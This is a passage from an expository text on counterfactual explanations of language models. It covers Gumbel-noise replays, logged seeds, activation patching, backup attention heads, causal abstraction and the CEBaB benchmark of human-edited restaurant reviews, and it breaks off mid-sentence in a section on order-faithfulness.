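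Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to look for side effects of common ways of altering a model. They took 500 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, had the original model continue them, and replayed the inferred noise through the altered model. Most of these sentences were unrelated to the alteration, so a perfectly targeted alteration would have left them unchanged. The most precise method was MEMIT, which rewrites individual facts stored in a model, for example to make it place the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand. Even with MEMIT, the counterfactual texts differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10–15%. Training a model to follow instructions also affected unrelated facts, and in one sentence it changed the Egyptian weightlifter Ahmed Hosny into a squash player.

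Another test used 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactual texts mentioned Rome, but 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details changed as well. In one text, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108.

An edit that changes the probabilities of the next token will have side effects with any kind of noise, because at least some texts have to come out differently. The size of those effects, however, depends on the use of Gumbel noise. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this method always makes the original token more likely to reappear than it would be in a fresh run. Some of the 45.4% of texts that still mentioned Paris may therefore be due to the method rather than a failed edit. A repeated token can also change meaning. If a user's question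 changes from "should I take the job?" to "should I turn down the job?", repeating the answer "yes" reverses the advice.

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to teaching. Students learn from examples of better work, but those examples may look nothing like their own writing. The program infers noise that would have led a language model to write the student's text, then reruns the model with that noise and a prompt for a different score. A setting called β multiplies the noise, and higher values keep the result closer to the original. On student summaries of reading passages, the agreement between the requested score and an automatic grader's score was 0.67, compared with 0.10 to 0.33 for three other methods. Similarity to the student's text was 0.39, higher than for two of the other methods and lower than for the third.

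Those results are useful for a writing tool, but they aren't evidence of what the student would have written. No language model produced the original, so the inferred noise doesn't correspond to anything that happened when the student wrote it. The program also takes a shortcut by requiring the score plus noise of the token that appeared to exceed the highest score before noise, which rules out some noise values that would have produced the same text. If β is not 1, the replay no longer follows the language model's own probabilities. These limitations matter little to a teacher who wants a similar but better summary.

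### Three answers from the same probabilities

Suppose a bank uses a language model that answers each application with one of two tokens, A for "refused" or B for "approved". For one applicant, the probability of A is 0.6, and it would be 0.5 if the prompt gave a higher income. The bank ran the model once, and it printed A. Would it still have printed A with the higher income?

With Gumbel noise, A wins if U(B) − U(A) is less than s(A) − s(B), which equals log(p(A)/p(B)). This threshold is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 before the change and log(0.5/0.5) = 0 after it. Any noise that makes A win after the change therefore also makes it win before, so A wins both times with probability 0.5. Given that A won before the change, it would win again with probability 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

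If the noise in the two situations is independent, the first result doesn't affect the second, and the probability is 0.5. The probability is lowest when A appears in both situations as rarely as possible. The chance of A appearing in both is then 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1, and dividing by 0.6 gives about 0.17.

| Noise | A both times | A, then B | B, then A | B both times | Chance that A stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
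| Gumbel | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Independent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Opposite extreme | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.17 |

In every row, A has a probability of 0.6 before the change and 0.5 after it. Running the model a million times on each prompt would confirm these two numbers but could not show which row is correct. Yet the bank's statement that "had your income been higher, the loan would have been approved" has a 17% chance of being true in the first row and an 83% chance in the last.

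Ravfogel and colleagues describe their method as generating true counterfactuals, but they acknowledge that the probabilities do not determine the counterfactuals and that using Gumbel noise is a choice. One of their two reasons for choosing it is *counterfactual stability*, which means that a change can replace the original token with another only if it makes the other token more likely relative to the original. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), which uses the same noise to study changes in prompts, gives an example with two tokens. If A appeared with a probability of 0.6 and the change raises this to 0.7, A is certain to appear again. This seems sensible, since it would be odd if making a token more likely had removed it. But Ravfogel and colleagues note that other kinds of noise also have this property.

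Their other reason comes from a 1927 theory of human choice by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which a person picks the option with the highest sum of a fixed value and random noise. If a model with more than two possible tokens chooses this way, and the noise for each token is independent and follows the same distribution, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. The proof is correct, but it applies only if the software does choose this way. Ravfogel and colleagues defend that assumption mainly by citing its long use in research on decisions. Researchers may have to rely on such a precedent when studying people, because nobody can inspect a brain in enough detail, but they can read the code that makes a language model's draw.

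### What a logged random seed settles

Software normally produces its random numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence. If the bank logged the seed when it processed the application, it can change the income in the prompt and run the model again with the same seed. The system is deterministic once the seed is treated as an input, so the bank doesn't have to infer any noise or choose a noise model. As long as the model, the sampling software and all the settings are unchanged, the bank observes what its system would have printed for the changed income.

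The counterfactual output depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. One common method, inverse CDF sampling, lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the token where a random number falls. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that counterfactuals from this method depend on the arbitrary order of the tokens.

Suppose the bank's model has a third token, C, for "needs review". A higher income changes the probabilities like this:

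- before: A 0.6, B 0.3, C 0.1
- after: A 0.5, B 0.1, C 0.4

Suppose also that the seed produces the random number 0.55. If the software orders the tokens A, B, C, then A covers 0 to 0.6 before the change and the software prints A. After the change, A covers only 0 to 0.5 and B covers 0.5 to 0.6, so it prints B. If the order is B, A, C, then A covers 0.3 to 0.9 before the change and 0.1 to 0.6 after it, so the software prints A both times. Both orderings use the same model and seed and give the same original answer, but the applicant would have been approved under one and refused under the other.

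Among all seeds that print A on the original input, the rerun would print A again 83% of the time if the tokens are ordered A, B, C and 50% of the time if they are ordered B, A, C. With Gumbel noise, the figure is 72% rather than 83% because the probabilities of the other tokens now matter too.

In the order A, B, C, the higher income turned a refusal into an approval even though it lowered the probability of approval from 0.3 to 0.1. If the bank's software really uses this order, its system would have approved the applicant at the higher income. Counterfactual stability rules out this kind of result, which could be called unnatural. A Gumbel calculation would give a more sensible answer, but for a different system from the one the bank used.

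The meaning of "the same random numbers" is less clear in longer texts. Once the two texts differ, a sampler that uses one random number per position still applies the twentieth number to the twentieth token of both, although the sentences may by then be about different things. A sampler that draws separate noise for every token in the vocabulary uses up the seed's sequence much faster, so with the same seed it uses different numbers at each position than the first sampler does.

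The bank can therefore use a logged seed to settle a dispute about one decision, if it also kept the exact model and software. The seed is a poor basis for general advice, because the result may depend on the order of a list that has nothing to do with the applicant. Without the seed, the bank can still run both prompts many times and tell the applicant that a higher income would have lowered the chance of refusal from 60% to 50%. Those probabilities are the same for every sampler that follows the model's probabilities.

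## Changing values inside the model

Rerunning a model on a changed prompt shows whether the change made a difference, but not where in the model it did so. A language model consists of layers, each of which takes lists of numbers from the layer before it and computes new ones for the next. Researchers call these numbers *activations*. Anyone who has the model itself, and not just access to its answers, can record or overwrite any of them during a run. The output the model would have produced with a different activation is also a prediction counterfactual.

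*Activation patching* means replacing a value inside a network with one recorded on another input and observing the change in output. Joshi and colleagues explain it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have output if its fifth layer had had the values it has for "The Colosseum is in". To find out, a researcher

1. runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and records the layer-5 values;
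2. runs it on the Eiffel Tower prompt and overwrites the layer-5 values with the recorded ones;
3. lets the remaining layers compute as usual and reads the output.

They give the answer "Rome" as an illustration, not as the result of a reported experiment. Anyone who knows how the model completes the Colosseum prompt could have predicted this answer, because in their notation each layer depends only on the layer before it. After the swap, layer 6 receives exactly what it receives for the Colosseum prompt, so the model must give the same answer as it does for that prompt. A swap at layer 4 or layer 20 would have the same result.

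Patching becomes informative when it replaces only part of a layer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) lists whole layers, attention heads and individual neurons as possible targets. A layer typically has a dozen or more attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another. If swapping one head's output turns "Paris" into "Rome", that swap was enough to change the answer in this run.

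Researchers usually measure how much the model's scores shift rather than whether its answer changes. In an example from *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), a model has processed "The manager" and should continue with "is". Researchers insert a value recorded when the model processed "The managers" and measure how far the scores shift from "is" toward "are".

### Whether one patched run answers a counterfactual

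Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the second level of the causal hierarchy. They argue that a counterfactual about the Eiffel Tower run requires all three of Pearl's steps, and that patching performs only the second, changing the variable. The first step, abduction, would require establishing what else about the model's state, beyond the recorded activations, led to "Paris", and the third, prediction, would require holding those factors fixed. They conclude that most counterfactual claims about the insides of language models are really interventional. In their view, checking the counterfactual versions would require controlled supervision, such as data in which one concept varies while the others stay the same.

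The opposing argument starts from how much researchers know about a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a Google DeepMind language model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat the network as a structural causal model. The prompt is the background factor, the activations are the variables inside the model, and the weights supply the equations. They write that "we know the causal model with complete certainty". *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adds that such a network has no internal randomness. The same input and intervention always produce the same activations and output, and chance enters only when a researcher samples the inputs or interventions.

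On this view, the three steps are as trivial for the Eiffel Tower run as they were for the bank's loan model. The researcher already has the prompt, overwrites the values, and runs the remaining layers to get the answer. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't apply because the researcher has the equations, and a logged seed reproduces any random choice of tokens.

This argument is right about single runs. The reply by Joshi and colleagues works only if some hidden factor outside the prompt, weights and seed affects the output, and they do not name one. Their paper is also less firm than its abstract. It leaves open the question of when patching a transformer, the usual type of language model, amounts to a counterfactual. Their codebook for classifying other people's claims puts patching on the third level if it concerns one particular prompt.

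They are more convincing when they say that a counterfactual must specify what stays fixed. "Had this head's output been different" could mean that later layers react to the change, or that they keep their values from the original run. McGrath and colleagues call the first result the total effect and the second the direct effect. The two can differ a lot, but researchers can compute both for the same prompt, so they only need to state which one they mean.

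Studies usually report an average over many prompts, but patching also gives a result for each prompt, because the researcher has the model's output with both the original value and the replacement.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, November 2026) also treats small neural networks as deterministic causal models but reaches a different conclusion about patching. Bleher counts overwriting a neuron as an intervention, not a counterfactual. To find what would have happened if a neuron had been silent, Bleher changes the network's input until the neuron falls silent, then reads the other neurons. This is a backtracking counterfactual because it keeps all the equations and changes the background factor. The paper therefore supports the claim that nothing in the network is hidden, but not the claim that a patched run is the counterfactual one should want.

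The warning from Joshi and colleagues matters more once a claim names a concept. The patched run shows that the output would have been "Rome" had layer 5 held these numbers, but it doesn't settle whether the output would have been "Rome" had the model represented the tower as being in Rome, because that depends on what the numbers mean. The Colosseum differs from the Eiffel Tower in age, material and purpose as well as in location, and the inserted values may encode any of these differences. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues note that a feature labeled "honesty" might equally well be labeled "formality" if honest texts in the test set also tend to be formal.

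Finding a concept in the activations does not show that the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an older language model from Google. A simple classifier could read words' parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but when researchers removed the information that such classifiers rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

One successful patch cannot show that a component is *the* mechanism behind an answer, because that claim means nothing else in the network could have produced the same effect. Joshi and colleagues point out that a component can be sufficient to change an answer without being necessary for it. For a single prompt, a researcher can test necessity by removing the component and running the model again. To show that the mechanism is unique, the researcher would also have to rule out the alternatives, which no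 fixed number of runs on one component can do.

### An audit of published claims

Joshi and colleagues also examined how often papers make stronger claims than their methods support. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 read 50 papers about the insides of AI models and extracted 186 claims. It rated each claim twice on the causal hierarchy, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording suggests. Patching, for example, rates a 2, while words such as "encodes", "performs" and "the circuit" rate a 3. (A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out a particular task.) A claim has a gap if its wording rates higher than its method.

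Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 had a gap (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. In a typical one-level gap, a paper described a patching result as "the circuit" for a task. Claims in abstracts had gaps about as often (53.3%) as claims elsewhere (52.9%), so the brevity of abstracts does not explain the gaps.

The ratings are not very reliable. Seven language models, again including Claude Opus 4.5, rated all the claims with the same codebook. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.66 on the methods but 0.56 on the wording, below the 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Agreement on how confident to be was 0.11. Fewer than half of the claims got a unanimous rating on whether they had a gap. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt, without the tools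 and human oversight of the first round, it found gaps in 41.9% of claims instead of 53.5%. Joshi and colleagues consider 47–54% the robust result, where the lower figure comes from excusing conventional phrases, but the 41.9% from the repeat is outside that range.

People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly because the recorded location in the paper was wrong. People did not independently rate the whole set, and the seven models may share the same mistakes because they all learned from texts about this field.

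The codebook also has problems. It counts "encodes" as third-level wording, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for researchers, at the end of the same paper, treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. A researcher who followed the checklist would show up in the audit with a gap of two levels. The codebook also counts "the circuit" as third-level wording because it suggests uniqueness, but Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that inferring uniqueness from the existence of a circuit is not a mismatch of levels. "May encode" gets the same rating as "encodes". The audit is reasonable evidence that papers in this field often use words with a stronger causal meaning than their experiments support. It doesn't give a reliable percentage, and Joshi and colleagues say that it does not measure whether the findings are wrong.

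### Backup causes

It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from patched outputs, even when they are all correct. Suppose a bank's network has one internal unit that switches on for low income and another that switches on for high debt, and the network refuses the loan if at least one is on (an OR gate).

| Low-income unit | High-debt unit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | refused |
| off | on | refused |
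| on | off | refused |
| off | off | approved |

For an applicant in the first row, switching off either unit alone does not change the decision. A researcher who tested the units one at a time might report that neither contributed to the refusal. Both counterfactuals are true ("had the low-income unit been off, the loan would still have been refused"), but they don't rule out that the units contributed. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Mueller borrows their example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it.

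Mueller recommends testing in both directions. For an applicant in the last row, switching on either unit produces a refusal, so this test finds both. If the network refused only applicants with both problems, switching units on one at a time would find neither, while switching them off one at a time would find both. Changing several components together is another remedy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 144 attention heads. A researcher can test all 10,296 pairs of heads, but not all of the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ groups of any size.

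In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet found simultaneous causes of this kind in a large language model. The contributions of several components usually add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect. Researchers had, however, found *preemption*, in which one component produces the effect and another would produce it if the first were removed, as if Suzy's rock had broken the bottle just before Billy's would have.

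The best-known case is in GPT-2 small. Given a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". Three attention heads do most of the name copying, and eight backup heads are known to take over if those three are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether a search could find the eight backup heads by ablating heads, which means removing their contributions. The first search ablated one head at a time in the intact model and ranked the heads by effect. A randomly chosen backup head had a 60% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen non-backup head, compared with 50% for a random ranking. The second search removed the three main heads first, then ranked the rest by how much their effect had grown. This raised the chance to 94%, but it required knowing which heads to remove first.

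### Compensation after ablation

McGrath and colleagues measured a similar response across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last word with values from 15 other prompts, then measured the model's score for its original answer. In their examples, when they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect.

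A second response came from late layers that process each word position separately. These layers normally lower the leading answer's score, but after an ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The amount of compensation was closely tied to how much the ablated layer had contributed. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the two explained 92% of the variation, and nearly all of the compensation came from the late layers lowering the score less.

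Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the score of "baseball". If everything else kept its original value, ablating the layer would lower the score by 2.0. If other parts of the model compensate for 70% of that loss, the score falls by only 0.6. The direct effect is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.6, and each is the correct answer to a different counterfactual question. A researcher who looked only at the total effect would seriously underestimate what the layer does in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues therefore ask whether the component responsible for an answer is the layer that produced it or the parts that would have compensated for its removal. More experiments can't settle this, because the answer depends on what "responsible" means.

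Earlier researchers had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding backups in a model trained without dropout.

More recent papers disagree about how much of this is repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that components already oppose each other in the intact model. If one head raises a name's score and another routinely lowers it in response, removing the first makes the second lower the score less. The score then falls less than expected, even though no backup head has started working. In the name-copying task, all seven heads that followed the relationship the paper describes opposed other heads in this way.

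*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The experiment removed, one after another, ten heads that fetch information from earlier in the text. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress repeated words lost almost all of their suppression. When the experiment instead left the fetching heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads, the backup heads hardly responded. A counterfactual about removing a head can therefore have a quite different answer from one about cutting a single connection from it.

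### Dependence that does not carry through

Tracing an explanation backward through the layers can fail, because the output may depend on component B, and B on component A, without the output depending on A. Mueller explains this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

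The same thing can happen with numbers. Suppose that switching A on sets B to 1 and C to −1, that both are 0 when A is off, and that the output is B + C. With A on, the output is 1 − 1 = 0. Setting B to 0 with C still at −1 changes the output to −1, so the output depends on B, and B depends on A. But switching A off leaves the output at 0, because A's effects on B and C cancel.

Dependence does carry through from A to the output if A can produce every value that B can take and affects the output only through B. Mueller considers this unlikely for single neurons or heads, because information has many other routes through a network. Both conditions hold for an entire layer, so the Colosseum swap was bound to succeed, but an entire layer is hard to interpret.

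Searches that keep only components with an effect on the final output can therefore leave gaps in an explanation. An earlier search for how Pythia 70M, another small model, produces the next number in a numbered list found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target instead of the model's output. This revealed a chain of features that detect first particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. The search also found a feature for numbered citations, which may reflect the test texts more than it reflects counting. But following every local dependence would soon make the explanation too large to read.

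### Values that no input produces

A patched run may also put the network into a state that it would never reach in normal use. Suppose the bank's network computes two internal values, a = income and b = 2 × income, both in thousands. Its score is b − a, and it approves scores of 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 has a = 40, b = 80 and a score of 40, so the network refuses the loan. If a researcher sets a to 0 and leaves b at 80, the score rises to 80 and the network approves the loan. This is a correct prediction counterfactual, but b is always twice a in normal use, so no applicant could be approved this way.

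Bleher avoids such combinations by changing the input. Lowering the income to 0 brings a to 0 and lowers b too. The score is then 0 rather than 80, and the loan is refused. Patching shows what a contributes when everything else stays the same, whereas changing the input shows what normally accompanies a low value of a.

Like all backtracking methods, Bleher's faces the difficulty that many different inputs may silence the same neurons. Bleher picks one by lowering the chosen neurons' activations at equal rates and making the smallest change to the input that achieves this. These rules are reasonable, but they don't follow from the network itself. Bleher has tried the method only on tiny networks that sort points on a plane into four quadrants. Even there, the path of inputs sometimes breaks off when a suitable end point exists.

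The choice of replacement matters in ordinary patching too. Replacing a value with zero or with its average over many texts can create impossible states. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle, so their average, the circle's center, is a state that never occurs. Values recorded on another prompt are ones the model did produce, but they may still be inconsistent with the rest of the run. Joshi and colleagues warn that an observed effect may then reflect how the patch was made and not what the component does. A researcher can check for this by repeating the patch with values from several prompts.

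### Several algorithms for one network

Explaining a network usually means describing it in fewer and more meaningful steps than its millions of multiplications. *Causal abstraction* makes this precise. It treats the proposed description as a small causal model, such as "add up the debts, then compare them with income", and asks whether the small model responds to interventions as the network does. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) states the exact condition. If τ translates states of the network into states of the small model, and ω translates interventions, then for every permitted intervention i,

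τ(network after i) = small model after ω(i).

Changing the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then changing the small model.

Researchers test this by swapping values between two inputs. For example, an algorithm can compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, by computing p = (x or y) and q = (x and y) and answering 1 if p is true and q is false. For the inputs 1 and 0, p is true and q is false, so the answer is 1. For 0 and 0, p is false. If we use this value of p in the first case, the algorithm answers 0. The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly represent p from the network's run on 0 and 0 into its run on 1 and 0, and checks whether the network's answer also becomes 0. The share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP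 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a public benchmark that applies the same principle to language models. A variable counts as identified only if intervening on it has the same effect as intervening on the matching component.

More than one algorithm can get a perfect score. XOR also has a solution that computes r = (x and not y) and s = (y and not x), and answers 1 if either is true. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR perfectly. They tested two candidate algorithms on it, and both had perfect accuracy, each in several different places in the network. They also searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone, and found many, each with several consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps.

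These networks are far smaller than a language model, but their small size made a complete search possible. In a larger network, a researcher who finds one algorithm that fits usually cannot list the others.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. The definition of causal abstraction allows the translation between activations and variables to be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly weak assumptions, such as that the network's activations still distinguish different inputs, any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. A sufficiently powerful translation can recover the input from the activations and perform the algorithm's computation itself, so the match is little evidence of how the network works.

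They confirmed this on untrained language models with random weights. With a powerful enough translation, these models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name-copying task that researchers had studied in GPT-2 small. They could also match the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task, to an algorithm for it. Bleher used a different method, which maps how groups of neurons affect one another, and also found that untrained networks often gave maps as large and complex as those of trained networks.

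The proof does not apply if the translation must be linear, so that it can rotate and rescale activations but not bend them, and most researchers do impose this restriction. It makes sense only if networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they store some of it nonlinearly. They know of no principled way to decide how complex the translation should be allowed to be. They also found that the translation needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, which suggests a partial remedy. A researcher can run the same test on a randomly initialized copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the copy just as well with an equally simple translation, the fit is not evidence of what the trained network does.

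*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that causal abstraction also allows no partial matches between an algorithm and the network. Interchange accuracy counts partial matches, but two algorithms that both score 90% may fail on entirely different inputs.

The patched runs are real observations, but they leave open which algorithm describes the network. Every algorithm that passes the test has to match the observed outputs, just as all the equations for savings had to match what the applicant had saved. Méloux and colleagues consider no longer requiring a single explanation, and asking only that an explanation predict the network's behavior or help people control it. If two algorithms have perfect scores, each correctly predicts the result of every swap at the places matched to its variables. A bank could use either one to forecast those runs,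 but it could not tell a refused applicant which of the two the network had followed.

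## Comparing explanations with counterfactual texts written by people or language models

Swapping numbers inside a network doesn't show what those numbers mean, so some researchers instead choose a named concept and change the text to vary it. Suppose an applicant asks whether a language model rejected their cover letter because of their gender. The letter has no gender field to edit, but it may show gender through a first name, a sports team, a career break or word choice. Someone has to decide what the letter would have said if a person of another gender had written it, which is an input counterfactual. Running the model on the new letter is easy, but it is uncertain whether the letter is what that person would have written.

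### The effect of a concept

The *causal concept effect* is the change in a model's output caused by changing a concept in the process that produced the input. If f is the model and the concept C changes from c to c′, the effect in a population of texts is

E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where E stands for an average. For one text x, it is

E[f(X) | x, do(C = c′)] − f(x).

The intervention changes the applicant's gender or a diner's meal, and X is the text that results. The second formula holds fixed the circumstances that led to x. It still contains an average because the same circumstances could have produced different wording. In practice, researchers usually write one new text x̃ and calculate f(x̃) − f(x).

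Suppose a model predicts the star rating of restaurant reviews, and only two things matter to it:

| | Service praised | Service criticized |
|---|---|---|
| Food praised | 5 | 3 |
| Food criticized | 2 | 1 |

For a review that praises both the food and the service, changing the food from good to bad has an effect of 2 − 5 = −3. For a review that praises the food and criticizes the service, the effect is 1 − 3 = −2. If half of all reviews praise the service, the effect in the population is −2.5.

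Comparing existing reviews would give a different number. Well-run restaurants tend to have both good food and good service. Suppose half of all reviews praise the food, and 80% of these also praise the service, compared with 20% of the reviews that criticize the food. The average prediction is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6 for good food and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 for bad food. The difference of −3.4 overstates the effect of food because it includes part of the effect of service. To isolate the effect of food, one has to hold service, the *confounding* concept, fixed.

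Holding the comments about service fixed is right only if a bad meal would not have changed them. A diner who praised both the food and the service might have been annoyed enough by a bad meal to complain about the waiter too. In that case, the correct new text gets 1 star and the effect is −4 instead of −3.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, the first large benchmark that compares explanations with counterfactual texts written by people. They took 2,299 reviews from the restaurant booking site OpenTable and paid workers to edit them. Each edit had to change what the review conveyed about one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unknown, and leave everything else as it was. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but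 rude waiter". This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five workers labeled the concepts in each text, and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended one.

With these pairs, the researchers could measure the effects of the concepts on any model that rates reviews. They trained BERT to predict the stars and compared its average response to each change with the change in the workers' own ratings:

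| Change from negative to positive | Change in BERT's prediction | Change in workers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. BERT ranks the effects in the right order, but its response to service is 45% too large. The workers' ratings also measure how readers judge an edited review, not how many stars the original diner would have given after a better meal.

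The benchmark's main purpose is to score explanation methods. A method predicts the effect of a change on the model's output for a review, and its error is the distance between this prediction and the effect measured with the human edit. Since the model gives a probability for each of the five ratings, an effect is a list of five numbers. The researchers used one distance that compares the lists as a whole, one that compares only their direction, and one that compares only their magnitude.

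As a baseline, they included simple matching. To estimate what better service would do to the lobster review, it picks another real review with good food, good service, good ambiance and no mention of noise, and uses the model's output for that one. These are the errors for BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | Overall | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
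| Matching | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

CONEXP subtracts one average prediction for existing reviews from another, as in the calculation that gave −3.4. S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the output from all four concept labels, then changes one label. TCAV and ConceptSHAP search for a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the concept. CausaLM and INLP are meant to remove the concept from the network's internal representation of the text.

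Abraham and colleagues write that matching was the best method at capturing both direction and size, but for BERT it was clearly best only on size. S-Learner had the lowest overall error, and INLP was about as good as matching on direction. The comparison is also uneven, because matching and S-Learner are given the change to estimate and predicted labels for every concept, whereas INLP is given neither. Still, this is a poor result for the more elaborate methods, because matching, which just picks a different diner's review of a different restaurant, did about as well or better. ConceptSHAP did worse than random guessing on two of the three measures.

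The reference texts also have errors. For 176 edits, there are two versions with the same original and goal. The two versions' ratings usually differ by at most one star, which the researchers consider a minor problem. It may be minor for averages over many reviews, if the differences cancel. But one star is as much as the average effect of changing the service from bad to good, so for a single review, the choice of editor can matter as much as the concept.

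Some edits also changed more than the concept. In one pair from the benchmark, the version with negative ambiance is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the version with no opinion about ambiance is "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The workers gave the first 1 star and the second 5 stars. The benchmark therefore records a four-star increase from removing the criticism of ambiance, a change that raises the rating by 0.91 stars on average. An explanation method that correctly predicted a small effect of ambiance would score badly on this pair.

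### Texts edited by a language model

Paying people to edit texts is slow and expensive, so Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used language models instead in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*. Like Moraffah and colleagues, they rank counterfactuals highest and acknowledge that the true ones can't be obtained in practice, so they use approximations.

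The first method is to have a language model write the counterfactual text. Someone first draws a causal diagram of the concepts, then prompts the language model to change one concept and hold confounding concepts fixed. Concepts that the change would affect may vary, unless one wants only the direct effect.

The second method is a better form of matching, and is much cheaper to run. The researchers trained a network to represent reviews as lists of numbers, so that similar lists mark good matches. The training used four kinds of comparison text for each review:

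- edits by ChatGPT that change the right concept;
- real reviews with the right labels for the other concepts;
- edits by ChatGPT that change a wrong concept;
- real reviews with wrong labels.

Training pulls the first two kinds toward the original review and pushes the last two away. To explain a prediction, the method picks the most similar existing review with the new value of the concept. This step needs no language model and took 0.27 seconds for 100 reviews, compared with 245 seconds for ChatGPT.

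Gat and colleagues tested both methods on CEBaB with 24 concept changes (six for each of the four concepts) and five models, from the small DistilBERT to a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The table gives the average of the three kinds of error, first with one counterfactual text per review and then with the average effect from ten:

| Source of the counterfactual text | One text | Ten texts |
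|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Simple matching | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Edited texts worked far better than matched ones. Adding the human edits to the reviews that learned matching could choose from reduced the method's error to 0.09, so the main obstacle for matching is that real reviews seldom include a close counterpart.

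These errors measure distance from what CEBaB's workers wrote, which helps explain why the small model did best. It was trained on thousands of edits made for the same benchmark, so it had learned to imitate the people who supplied the answers. That is useful if their edits are right, but if the workers systematically left out something a real diner would have changed, a model that learned the same omission would score better for it.

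The improvement from using ten texts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging reduces random variation whatever the texts are. The improvement occurred even with random reviews, and ten random reviews are no closer than one to what the diner would have written.

### Order-faithfulness

Gat and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer counterfactual methods. They propose a minimum requirement for any faithful explanation method, which they call *order-faithfulness*. If S is the score that the method gives to a concept change, then for any two changes

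E[S(first)] > E[S(second)] exactly when effect(first) > effect(second),

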